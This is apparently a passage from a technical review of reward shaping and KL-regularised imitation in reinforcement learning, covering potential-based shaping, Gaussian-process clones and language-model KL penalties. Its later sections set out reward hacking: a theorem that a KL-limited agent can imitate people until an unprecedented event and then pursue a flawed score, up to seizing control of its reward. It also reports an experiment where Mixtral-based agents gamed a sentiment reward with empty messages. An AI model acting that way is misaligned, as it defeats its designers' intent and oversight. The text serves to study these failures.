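The bonus can cause two different failures, depending on its sign. Because the agent usually receives nothing more after an episode ends, a bonus that is always positive favours long episodes, while one that is always negative favours short ones.

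If every episode lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant to each step's reward doesn't change the best policy. The plain logarithm and the log-ratio to a uniform choice, which differ only by a constant, are then interchangeable. The choice matters for the delivery robot because loops make its episodes longer. With $\ln p$, a loop never raises the robot's total reward, but with $\ln(p/0.25)$, a loop at confidence 0.9 raises it when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.78.

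*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found both biases in adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL. It illustrates the long-episode bias with three states: a start, a middle state and a goal. The teacher goes from the start to the middle, then to the goal. A second policy goes from the start to the middle, returns to the start, then goes to the middle and the goal. A perfect discriminator gives zero reward for returning to the start, because the teacher never does so. The step from the start to the middle makes up half of each policy's actions, so $D$ is 0.5 there. The step from the middle to the goal makes up half of the teacher's actions and a quarter of the second policy's, so $D$ is 2/3.

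With GAIL's reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, those two steps earn 0.69 and 1.10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the teacher's path returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44. The detour returns more because it collects the reward for the first step twice, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the step that the teacher never takes. The teacher's path would return more only if the first step earned less than about 2% of what the final step earns.

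The bias can also make a learned reward look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose task reward includes a bonus for every step that it stays up. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every pair, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. It scored around 1,000 without using any demonstrations, which was about a third of the teacher's score and more than a cloned policy achieved. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward contains any information about the teacher.

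The same reward failed on tasks where speed matters. People in virtual-reality headsets demonstrated two tasks for a simulated robot arm, reaching for one of three blocks and pushing one block against another. Given 600 of these demonstrations, an agent trained on $-\ln(1-D)$ did not learn to imitate them at all. The logit reward can be positive or negative. At the start of training, it is negative at nearly every step because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so agents often learn to end the episode early.

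Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for the time after the episode ends. They add an artificial "episode over" state to both the teacher's and the agent's data, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If the teacher finishes quickly, the discriminator treats being finished as teacher-like and rewards it. With this change, the arm learned quickly from the same kind of human demonstrations. The method suits a discriminator that keeps training on the agent's behaviour. A frozen cloned policy can't provide this reward because there is no action to predict after the episode ends.

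### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that cannot change which policy is best. An engineer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

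The agent gains extra reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. This extra reward provably does not change which policies are optimal.

The proof is short. Suppose an episode passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

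The sum telescopes because each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount factor, when it leaves. If the potential of every final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent can't influence because it depends only on where the episode began. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The same holds in a task that never ends if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then shrinks to zero.

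The delivery robot can use a potential that starts at zero and rises by $0.9\lambda$ with each step along the teacher's route, reaching $4.5\lambda$ after the fifth. The goal is a final state, so its potential is zero. The robot therefore gains $0.9\lambda$ on each of the first five steps and loses $4.5\lambda$ on the sixth. The route's total reward is 4 for any $\lambda$ and the shortcut's is 7, so the shortcut is always better. A loop returns the robot to the potential it started with, so each lap adds no bonus but still incurs the step penalties. In the unfamiliar streets, the robot loses the potential of its current state whether it enters the ditch or reaches the goal, so the goal remains better by 5. The bonus still comes early in the episode, when it can guide a robot that has never reached the goal.

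The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that it also applies to the state in which a time limit ends an episode. Suppose the limit is 5 steps and the engineer forgets to set the potential to zero there. A robot that follows the teacher's route until time runs out keeps the whole $4.5\lambda$. At $\lambda = 3$, its total is 8.5, which is more than the shortcut's 7 even though the robot never makes a delivery.

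Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials may lead to a worse policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the engineer knows certain things about how the environment responds to actions. A plain confidence bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, as it is for the delivery robot below the 0.59 threshold. But that threshold depends on the lengths and values of the available routes, which an engineer seldom knows before training.

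Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the task reward, even when that reward leaves out something the teacher cared about. If the teacher avoided the shortcut because it crosses a flower bed, but the task reward doesn't account for flowers, the robot's best policy is still to run across them.

### Potentials for actions and potentials that change

A predictor's confidence depends on the action as well as the state, while the potential in the theorem depends only on the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the formula to pairs of state and action:

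$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a).$$

The sum still telescopes, but it leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's choice of $a_0$. If the delivery robot uses $\lambda$ times the confidence as its potential, the teacher's first step is worth $4 - 0.9\lambda$ and the shortcut's first step is worth $7 - 0.1\lambda$. The added reward therefore penalizes the action it was meant to encourage. To correct this, the agent adds the potential back when it compares actions and picks the one with the highest $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$. After enough training, this restores the true ranking, because the values $Q$ learned with the extra reward are too low by exactly $\Phi(s,a)$. Early in training, when the estimates contain little information, the added potential steers the agent towards the teacher's actions.

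Devlin and Kudenko dealt with potentials that change during training. As Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, summarise it, the extra reward becomes

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent is in the two states. The guarantee survives because the agent pays back on departure what it received on arrival. If a state had a potential of 2 when the agent entered, and an update then raised it to 5, the agent must still pay 2 when it leaves. An implementation that recomputes the old state's potential with the new function charges 5, and the sum no longer cancels. An engineer who wants to lower $\lambda$ over time can treat $\lambda_t\Phi(s)$ as a changing potential and keep the guarantee throughout.

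Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two extensions to turn any reward $R^{\dagger}$, such as a confidence bonus, into a potential. While acting, the agent learns a second table of values, $\Phi^{\dagger}(s,a)$, from the reward $-R^{\dagger}$ and uses it as the potential. In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) show that once the table has settled, the extra reward $F$ equals $R^{\dagger}$. They also present the guarantee as holding for all these variants.

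The two claims are consistent only if the agent adds the potential back when it compares routes. Otherwise, with $R^{\dagger}$ equal to $\lambda$ times the confidence, the delivery robot would again earn $5.4\lambda$ on the teacher's route and $0.3\lambda$ on the shortcut, and the threshold of 0.59 would return. The settled potentials of the two first steps are $-5.4\lambda$ and $-0.3\lambda$, so adding them brings the totals back to 4 and 7.

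### Potentials built from demonstrations

The theorem doesn't specify which potential to use. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, which would make learning easy but is also what the agent is trying to find out. Demonstrations offer a rough substitute for those values.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration Through Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) give a state-action pair a high potential if the teacher took that action in a similar state. The potential falls along a bell curve as the states grow further apart. They report that, compared with Human-Agent Transfer, the rule-based system from the soccer experiments, this method needs far fewer demonstrations, learns much faster and works better with imperfect teachers.

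Suay and colleagues wanted a potential that generalises beyond the recorded states. They use inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would explain the teacher's behaviour. This function is a weighted sum of state features, with the weights fitted to the recordings. The static version uses the sum as the potential, while the dynamic version uses it as the reward $R^{\dagger}$ from which the agent learns a changing potential.

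They tested both versions and the two earlier methods in a maze and in *Super Mario Bros.*, with ten human demonstrations for each. In the maze, each step gave a reward of −1 and each collision −10. The demonstrator, the paper's first author, averaged −327.5 in the maze and 1,224 points on randomly generated Mario levels. The table shows how many episodes each agent needed to overtake the demonstrator, and its average Mario score after 20,000 episodes.

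| Agent | Maze, episodes to overtake | Mario, episodes to overtake | Mario, final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 110 | 11,000 | 1,410 |
| Human-Agent Transfer | 135 | never | 867 |
| Similarity potential (Brys and colleagues) | 136 | 12,000 | 1,268 |
| Static potential (Suay and colleagues) | 90 | 10,000 | 1,432 |
| Dynamic potential (Suay and colleagues) | 115 | 4,000 | 1,399 |

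The dynamic potential gave the clearest benefit. In Mario, the agent using it overtook the person in about a third of the time the agent without demonstrations needed. Its final score was no better than the other agent's, as expected from the theorem, because the method speeds up learning without changing the goal. Shortening the recordings from 953 observations each to 100 slowed learning but didn't significantly change the final score. In the maze, the agent with the static potential learned fastest, although it scored −7,973 in its first episode, much worse than the unaided agent's −3,730.

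The similarity potential performed worse here than in Brys and colleagues' tests. Suay and colleagues suggest that it works best with a few consistent demonstrations, since ten recordings of the same task may contain conflicting actions. *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), an earlier comparison by the same group on three small control problems, also found that potentials from inverse reinforcement learning can be more resilient to bad demonstrations. The final Mario scores need some caution, because the paper describes Human-Agent Transfer's low score as significant, but its test against the agent without demonstrations gives a p-value of 0.72.

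*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) uses a single recording that contains only the teacher's states. At each step, the agent's goal is the state that the teacher reached at the next step, and the potential is minus the distance to that goal. If the agent was 3 squares from its goal and is now 2 squares from the next one, its potential has risen from −3 to −2 and, without discounting, it receives an added reward of 1. Because the goal changes from step to step, D-Shape includes it in the state that the agent sees, which makes the potential a function of the state, as the theorem requires. The agent also learns from relabelled experience, in which a state that it reached replaces the original goal.

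In the tests, the agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. The grids had sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares. Some of the recordings ended in the wrong place, up to 6 squares from the true goal on the smaller grids and up to 12 on the largest. D-Shape still converged to the best possible return with every recording, over 30 training runs for each setting. A comparison agent that received the negative distance as a plain bonus also found the best policy when the researchers tuned the bonus's weight. But with a poor recording and a weight of 25, it moved away from the best return, as in the two-route problem.

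Wang, Warnell and Stone found that D-Shape learned faster than every alternative they tried, including the similarity potential, and that most of the improvement came from the shaping. But the grids suit the method unusually well. They have no obstacles, so when the recording leads to the true goal, the distance to the recorded state is close to the number of steps left. The researchers point out that D-Shape can help only if its potential is useful.

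### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem compares policies by their true returns. It doesn't say how long an agent will take to find the best one.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that store their estimates $Q(s,a)$ in a table. One receives the extra reward, and the other instead starts with the potential $\Phi(s)$ added to each of its estimates. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates, and they choose actions with identical probabilities under all the usual rules. A fixed potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects.

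Wiewiora warns that when the initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. For the delivery robot, a potential that is high along the teacher's route and low elsewhere makes the shortcut look poor until the robot has tried it. The shortcut is still the best policy, but the robot may not discover it before the engineer stops training. The Mario results fit this pattern. After 20,000 episodes, the agent with the similarity potential was still behind the one without demonstrations, 1,268 to 1,410, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

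An agent can fail to learn a task even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best obtainable return as its potential, so that every correct move earned zero and every wrong move earned less. The agent learned quickly when its estimates all started at zero, but didn't learn the task within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or at −1. With high initial estimates, the agent has to try every action, possibly several times, before it can identify the correct one. With low initial estimates, a wrong move tried early can look better than the moves the agent hasn't tried, so the agent keeps repeating that move.

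One remedy is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except in final states. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a constant of −20 raises the reward of every ordinary step by 1, which cancels a step cost of 1. The total over an episode stays neutral because the agent also receives an extra 20 when it enters a final state. However, it receives the 20 at any ending, including a time-out. In Müller and Kudenko's tests with a step cost, some agents learned the task very quickly, while others kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out. With unlimited training, those others would eventually have found the goal.

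Neural networks weaken the connection further, because updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko trained networks to balance a pole on a cart, with a potential that rewarded keeping the pole upright. Adding a constant to the potential shouldn't change the best policy, but agents whose constant raised the reward of each step failed almost completely. Those with no constant, or one that lowered the reward, learned faster than agents without shaping. There is little evidence on larger problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that earlier tests mostly used grids or other small systems, and that most successes in robotics relied on plain added rewards, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

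### Keeping predicted takeovers out of the value estimate

Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and apply the human's influence where the agent updates its policy. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in WHIRL, a system for a robot arm with a 16-joint hand. Like Res-HIL, WHIRL learns corrections to a frozen cloned policy while an operator stands ready to take over, in this case by pressing a pedal. A model trained on the logs predicts one step ahead, estimating the robot's next state, the reward, whether the episode will end, and the probability $\hat p$ that the operator will take over.

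The system has two learning components. The critic estimates the return $Q(s,a)$, and the actor chooses the actions. Predictions of the next state, the reward and the end of the episode help to train the critic. The takeover probability goes only to the actor, which learns to favour actions with a high $Q$ and, with a weight of 0.4, a high value of

$$J = \hat r - \hat d - 0.4\,\hat p - u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d$ the predicted probability that the episode ends, and $u$ the model's uncertainty about the next state.

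Yin and colleagues keep the prediction out of $Q$ because it describes the operator's behaviour rather than how much an action harms the task. An operator takes over partly because of real danger and partly because of habit or how much attention they can spare. If the penalty were part of the reward, the critic would carry it back from each state to all the states that lead there. The operator's habits would then alter the value of whole routes, and the robot could become too cautious even in open space, where no one would intervene. With the prediction kept separate, its errors affect only the choice of the current action.

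In WHIRL, the takeover term changes an action's score by at most 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, whereas a penalty of 0.16 per step inside the reward could add up to more than 5 over a long episode at WHIRL's discount of 0.97. However, the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved doesn't cover this design. If the operator is certain to take over after one action and certain not to after another, the actor may choose the second even though its $Q$ is lower by 0.1. Yin and colleagues describe the property as "optimality invariance", but the design protects only the value estimate, and the policy can still change.

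In tests without an operator's help, WHIRL succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts on five tasks, compared with 60% to 83% for a similar system without the predictive model. When Yin and colleagues set the weight on $\hat p$ to zero in two of the tasks, the robot needed the operator's help for longer during training, so the takeover term seems to contribute. They did not include a version with the penalty inside the reward, so their main argument remains untested. Each result also comes from a single training run with one operator, who knew which system was running, and the predictor learned that operator's habits.

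## What the predictor says in situations the teacher never showed

A frozen predictor returns a confidence for every state the agent reaches, including states that resemble nothing in the demonstrations. In those states, it can fail by putting nearly all its confidence on one action without any evidence, so that the agent receives a large penalty for doing anything else. It can also fail by spreading its confidence over many actions, including some that the teacher would never take. Spreading confidence is appropriate when there is no evidence, but it lets the agent take those actions with little penalty.

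### False certainty

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found false certainty in a common design. At each step the agent earns the task reward minus a KL penalty, $r - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is a cloned policy and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight. Because the actions are continuous, the clone returns a bell curve. Its neural network takes the state and outputs a mean $\mu_0$, the action it expects from the teacher, and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the spread it expects around that action. If the agent's own policy is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is

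$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi_0) = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2} .$$

Suppose the agent's steering has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean differs from the clone's by 0.2. If $\sigma_0$ is also 0.1, the divergence is 2. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.01, the divergence is about 247. With the smaller $\sigma_0$, even an agent that matched the clone's mean exactly would have a divergence of about 47, because its steering varies more than the clone's.

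*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes the same effect as a limit on distance. It shows that, for Gaussian policies, capping the KL divergence in every state also caps the distance between the two policies' means. If their standard deviations are equal, a cap of 2 lets the means differ by up to two standard deviations, which is 0.2 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.02 when it is 0.01.

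Rudner and colleagues found that this limit can be tightest where the clone has the least evidence to justify it. They trained a clone to open a door with a simulated five-fingered hand and plotted its variance, $\sigma_0^2$, across the possible states. The variance was small along the recorded trajectories and fell almost to zero away from them, where it kept falling as training went on.

This happens because training a clone maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, which makes $\sigma_0$ match the variation in the teacher's actions only in states the teacher visited. The demonstrations contain no evidence of what $\sigma_0$ should be elsewhere, so training does not penalise confident wrong predictions there.

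### Exploding gradients

A narrow bell curve also disrupts learning. The agent's network improves through small adjustments that follow the gradient, the direction in which the estimated return rises fastest after subtracting the penalty. With a bell-curve clone, one part of that gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a} \ln \pi_0(a|s) = -\frac{a - \mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} .$$

For an action 0.2 above the clone's mean, this is −20 at a $\sigma_0$ of 0.1 and −2,000 at 0.01. The task's part of the gradient stays the same size, so the push towards the clone's mean can outweigh it. As $\sigma_0$ approaches zero, the push grows without limit.

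To test this on simulated walking robots, Rudner and colleagues fixed the clone's mean to that of a policy that reached 60% of the best performance. They changed only the clone's variance, setting it to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. With smaller variances, the penalties and gradients became very large, and the agents' returns grew more slowly or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

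Several obvious repairs did not work. A bonus for wider predictions raised the clone's variance, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them. Penalising large network weights didn't correct this pattern either. A Laplace distribution has thicker tails than a bell curve, so its gradient grows only with $1/\sigma_0$, yet agents tied to a Laplace clone learned nothing useful in two tasks with the simulated hand. Setting a minimum variance isn't enough either. Rudner and colleagues already used a minimum of about 0.01 for their trained neural clones, which keeps the penalty finite but doesn't make the clone less certain in strange states than in familiar ones.

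### The Gaussian-process remedy

Rudner and colleagues' solution replaces the clone's network with a Gaussian process, a model that computes its predictions directly from the recorded pairs. The engineer chooses a kernel $k(s,s')$, a function that measures how similar two states are. If $S$ stands for all the recorded states, the variance of the prediction in a new state $s$ is

$$\sigma_0^2(s) = k(s,s) - k(s,S)\,k(S,S)^{-1}\,k(S,s) .$$

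The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the amount by which the recordings reduce it. (The paper prints a plus sign between them, which would make the recordings increase the uncertainty.)

With a single recorded state and the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two states, the predictor's variance is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. At a distance of 0.1 the standard deviation is about 0.1, and at a distance of 3 it is almost 1. A disagreement of 0.2 therefore adds about 2 to the divergence near the recorded state but only 0.02 far from it, where the agent is nearly free to follow the task reward.

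In the door task, the agent had 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each and received a reward only when it succeeded. With the Gaussian process, it reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 practice steps. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many.

To check whether a better average prediction explained this, Rudner and colleagues also compared clones that shared the Gaussian process's mean and differed only in variance. A policy that follows this mean alone opens the door about 80% of the time, and training was supposed to improve on that. The agent trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded almost every time. When the variance came from an ensemble of networks, or from dropout (switching off random parts of one network and measuring how much its predictions change), the agent never succeeded more than 20% of the time and eventually got worse.

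The remedy seems to matter most when there are few recordings. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ensembles and dropout were competitive with the Gaussian process when each had 15 demonstrations. The Gaussian process did just as well with only one demonstration of 1,000 recorded steps.

Replacing a network with a Gaussian process slows training. On HalfCheetah, the time for one round rose from 12 to 16 seconds with 1,000 recorded steps, and from 12 to 47 seconds with 15,000. The Gaussian process also needs a kernel that measures similarity sensibly, which is difficult for camera images. Ciosek's distance reward has the same problem, and Rudner and colleagues name image inputs as a subject for further research. They ran all these tests in simulation.

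### When doubt leaves the agent free

A wide prediction leaves the agent free to learn from the task reward in states the teacher never showed. That freedom helps if the task reward is right but is dangerous if it is flawed, because the demonstrations no longer restrain the agent in states where it may find new ways to exploit the flaw.

A simple clone that counts shows how this happens. For tasks with a finite number of states, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) derives a clone with the probabilities

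$$\pi_{\text{BC}}(a|s) = \frac{N(s,a) + 1}{N(s) + A} ,$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times the recordings contain state $s$, $N(s,a)$ the number of times the teacher took action $a$ there, and $A$ the number of possible actions. Take the drone with four commands. If the teacher met a state 96 times and always went left, the clone gives left a probability of 0.97 and each other command 0.01. An agent that always climbs there has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6. In a state that the teacher never met, every command has probability 0.25, and any choice costs $\ln 4$, or 1.4. That includes flying into a wall. The clone's answer is reasonable given its data, but it hardly discourages anything.

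### The KL penalty in language models

Language models are the best-known systems with this kind of restraint. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it to predict text that people wrote. Many then apply reinforcement learning, often with a reward from a second model that estimates human ratings. In *Lecture 10*, on language-model training, Lambert describes the aim of this stage as maximizing the reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

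This penalty contains a surrogate reward. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, writes the penalised reward for a single action in a form equivalent to

$$r - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = r + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s) - \beta \ln \pi(a|s) ,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The term $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-probability reward from earlier, with $\beta$ as the surrogate weight. The people who wrote the training text are the teachers, their text is the set of demonstrations, and the reference model is the frozen predictor. At $\beta = 0.1$, a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.5 loses 0.07, and one to which it gives 0.001 loses 0.69.

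On average, the last term equals $\beta$ times the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how random it is. *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference* (2024) makes the same split and explains that the log-probability part prevents the model from drifting too far, while the entropy part promotes exploration. An agent that received no other reward would do best by copying the reference model's probabilities exactly, but if the entropy part were removed, it would do best by always producing the most probable text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the two parts separate weights, so developers can encourage more varied text without weakening the pull towards the reference model.

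*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) says that all the leading language models of the time had been trained with such a penalty. Lambert notes that practice differs when the reward comes from answers that can be verified. A later section covers training without a penalty.

People disagree about whether the penalty restrains more than style. A forum post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, argues from intuition that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence, so it prevents gibberish but can still allow fluent paragraphs that lead to reward hacking, in which the model collects the reward without doing what its designers intended. Cohen and colleagues prove something similar for an idealised predictor.

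### Close to the imitator, far from the person

An engineer who adds a KL penalty usually wants the agent to stay close to a person's behaviour, but the penalty only measures closeness to an imitator, a predictor trained on that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues show that, under the KL divergence, the agent can be close to the imitator and the imitator close to the person without the agent being close to the person.

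Suppose a person never runs a red light, but an imitator trained on a finite recording of that person gives running one a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. An agent that runs red lights 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it does something the person never does.

Training can guarantee only the first of these numbers. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that the person's divergence from the clone shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. This limits the penalty for the clone giving too little probability to what the person does. The clone may still give too much probability to things the person never does, and an agent can exploit that.

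### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an imitator that reasons perfectly from limited data. The imitator considers every computer program that could predict the person's actions. At the start, an $n$-bit program has a weight of $2^{-n}$, so short programs count most. After each action, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the programs that predicted it well. Its forecast, $\xi$, is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts. This scheme, Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run.

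The agent maximises a score $U$, such as the sum of its rewards, which the designers have specified slightly wrong. The theorem matters when a nearly perfect score is a bad sign, for instance because the surest way to get one is to seize control of the reward. In that case, the designers want the penalty to keep the agent from scoring that high.

Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $x$, and let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. The theorem states that once $E$ happens, then for any score $v$ below the best achievable there is a policy that scores more than $v$ and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions together, is at most

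$$\Delta \ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d .$$

The theorem as printed divides by $\ln 2$, which gives a looser but still valid limit. $K(U)$ is small if the score just adds up rewards, and $K(E)$ is small if the event is easy to describe. The third term is the length of a number, the target score $v$ times the probability $\xi(h)$ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The proof uses this number to decide when to stop searching for a good policy. This term is the hardest to interpret. Adjusting $v$ can make the number simple, though this may lower the score. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search and a few if-statements.

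The proof builds the policy out of the imitator's own doubts:

1. Take any program that might explain the person's behaviour. Write a second version that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pursues the highest score.
2. The second version is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
3. Until $E$ happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
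4. When $E$ happens, the second versions together therefore hold at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the total weight. The imitator gives at least that probability to the person becoming a score-maximiser, and a policy that does so pays at most $\Delta \ln 2$.

Most of this penalty comes from the agent's first few actions. Suppose the score-maximising programs have a thousandth of the weight and predict each of the agent's actions with certainty, and all the others give each action a probability of 1%. The penalty for the first action is 4.5, because the imitator gives it a probability of only about 1.1%. That action also raises the weight of the score-maximising programs from 0.1% to 9%, so the penalty falls to 2.3 for the second action, 0.09 for the third and about 0.001 for the fourth. However long the agent continues, the total never exceeds $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9.

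A limit per action can therefore be misleading. If $\Delta$ were 1,000 bits, the total penalty would be at most 693, which averages less than 0.001 per action over a million actions. But an agent can imitate the person until something new happens, then use its whole allowance at that moment.

The theorem only shows that such a policy exists. A weak agent may never find it.

### Why more data helps slowly

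The limit in the theorem doesn't depend on how long the person was recorded. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred. After a month of recording, "the first time it snows" may not have happened yet, while after ten years the events that still haven't happened take longer to describe, so $K(E)$ is larger and the agent incurs a larger penalty.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Their proof uses the fact that reaching step $T$ is always a new event. Some very large numbers, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions, and there is always another such number ahead.

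This proof is less worrying for practical systems than it sounds, because a real predictor would have little basis for predicting that a person's behavior will change at a round-numbered time step. Cohen and colleagues' comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive. Developers have enormous datasets, but their cars still encounter road conditions that are not in the data.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. Total variation distance, for example, increases by the same amount when an action's probability rises from 0 to 1% as when it rises from 50% to 51%. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is limited only by its total variation distance from the reference policy, every action it takes more often than that policy does maximises the flawed score, even if the reference policy copies the person perfectly. The KL divergence is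 at least infinite when the agent gives any probability to an action the reference policy would never take.

### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, which was trained only to predict text. The agent wrote one side of a conversation between a tutor and a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's side. After each student reply, a small program rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

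Mixtral was also the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per unit of KL divergence, but either the penalty had no effect once the agent had found a high-reward strategy, or the agent never started learning. They then built a policy network with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats (units of KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms) and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

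The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the tutor tended to produce an empty reply, which the rating program scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty messages are also short, so more of them fit into an episode, and their rewards add up. These agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. They used most of their budget in the first few messages. After that, staying silent used little of it, because Mixtral had come to predict more silence. The agents with 10 nats used almost all their budget on the same switch to silence and were silent less reliably.

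OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated plain Mixtral better than the 20-nat agents in 89% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agents in 85%. When Cohen and colleagues halved the budget per token by doubling the length of the conversation and keeping the total budget the same, the agents behaved no more like Mixtral. Empty messages became more common with 20 nats and stayed about as common with 10.

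A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data shows a tutor who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agents differed much more from the people who wrote the data than from the model of those people. Cohen and colleagues did not measure this, but it is plausible.

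The experiment supports two steps of the argument: a predictor trained on human text allows simple behaviour that people rarely show, and an agent can find that behaviour and settle into it with little penalty. It doesn't test whether near-perfect scores generally come from simple policies, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from earning a high score. The agents also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, so that step remains untested too. Both untested steps depend on ideal Bayesian prediction, which ordinary training may not produce. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found that a language model trained on the correct answers to a flight-recommendation task fell short of near-Bayesian behaviour, while one trained on the answers of an ideal Bayesian model came close to it. Rudner and colleagues' clones were even further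 from the ideal because they became more certain where they had no data.

In the peer-reviewed version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. Mixtral is even older, so the result is little guide to what a more capable agent could find.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives an action a high probability only if every plausible explanation of the person's behavior does. It ranks the candidate programs from highest to lowest current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining programs gives it.

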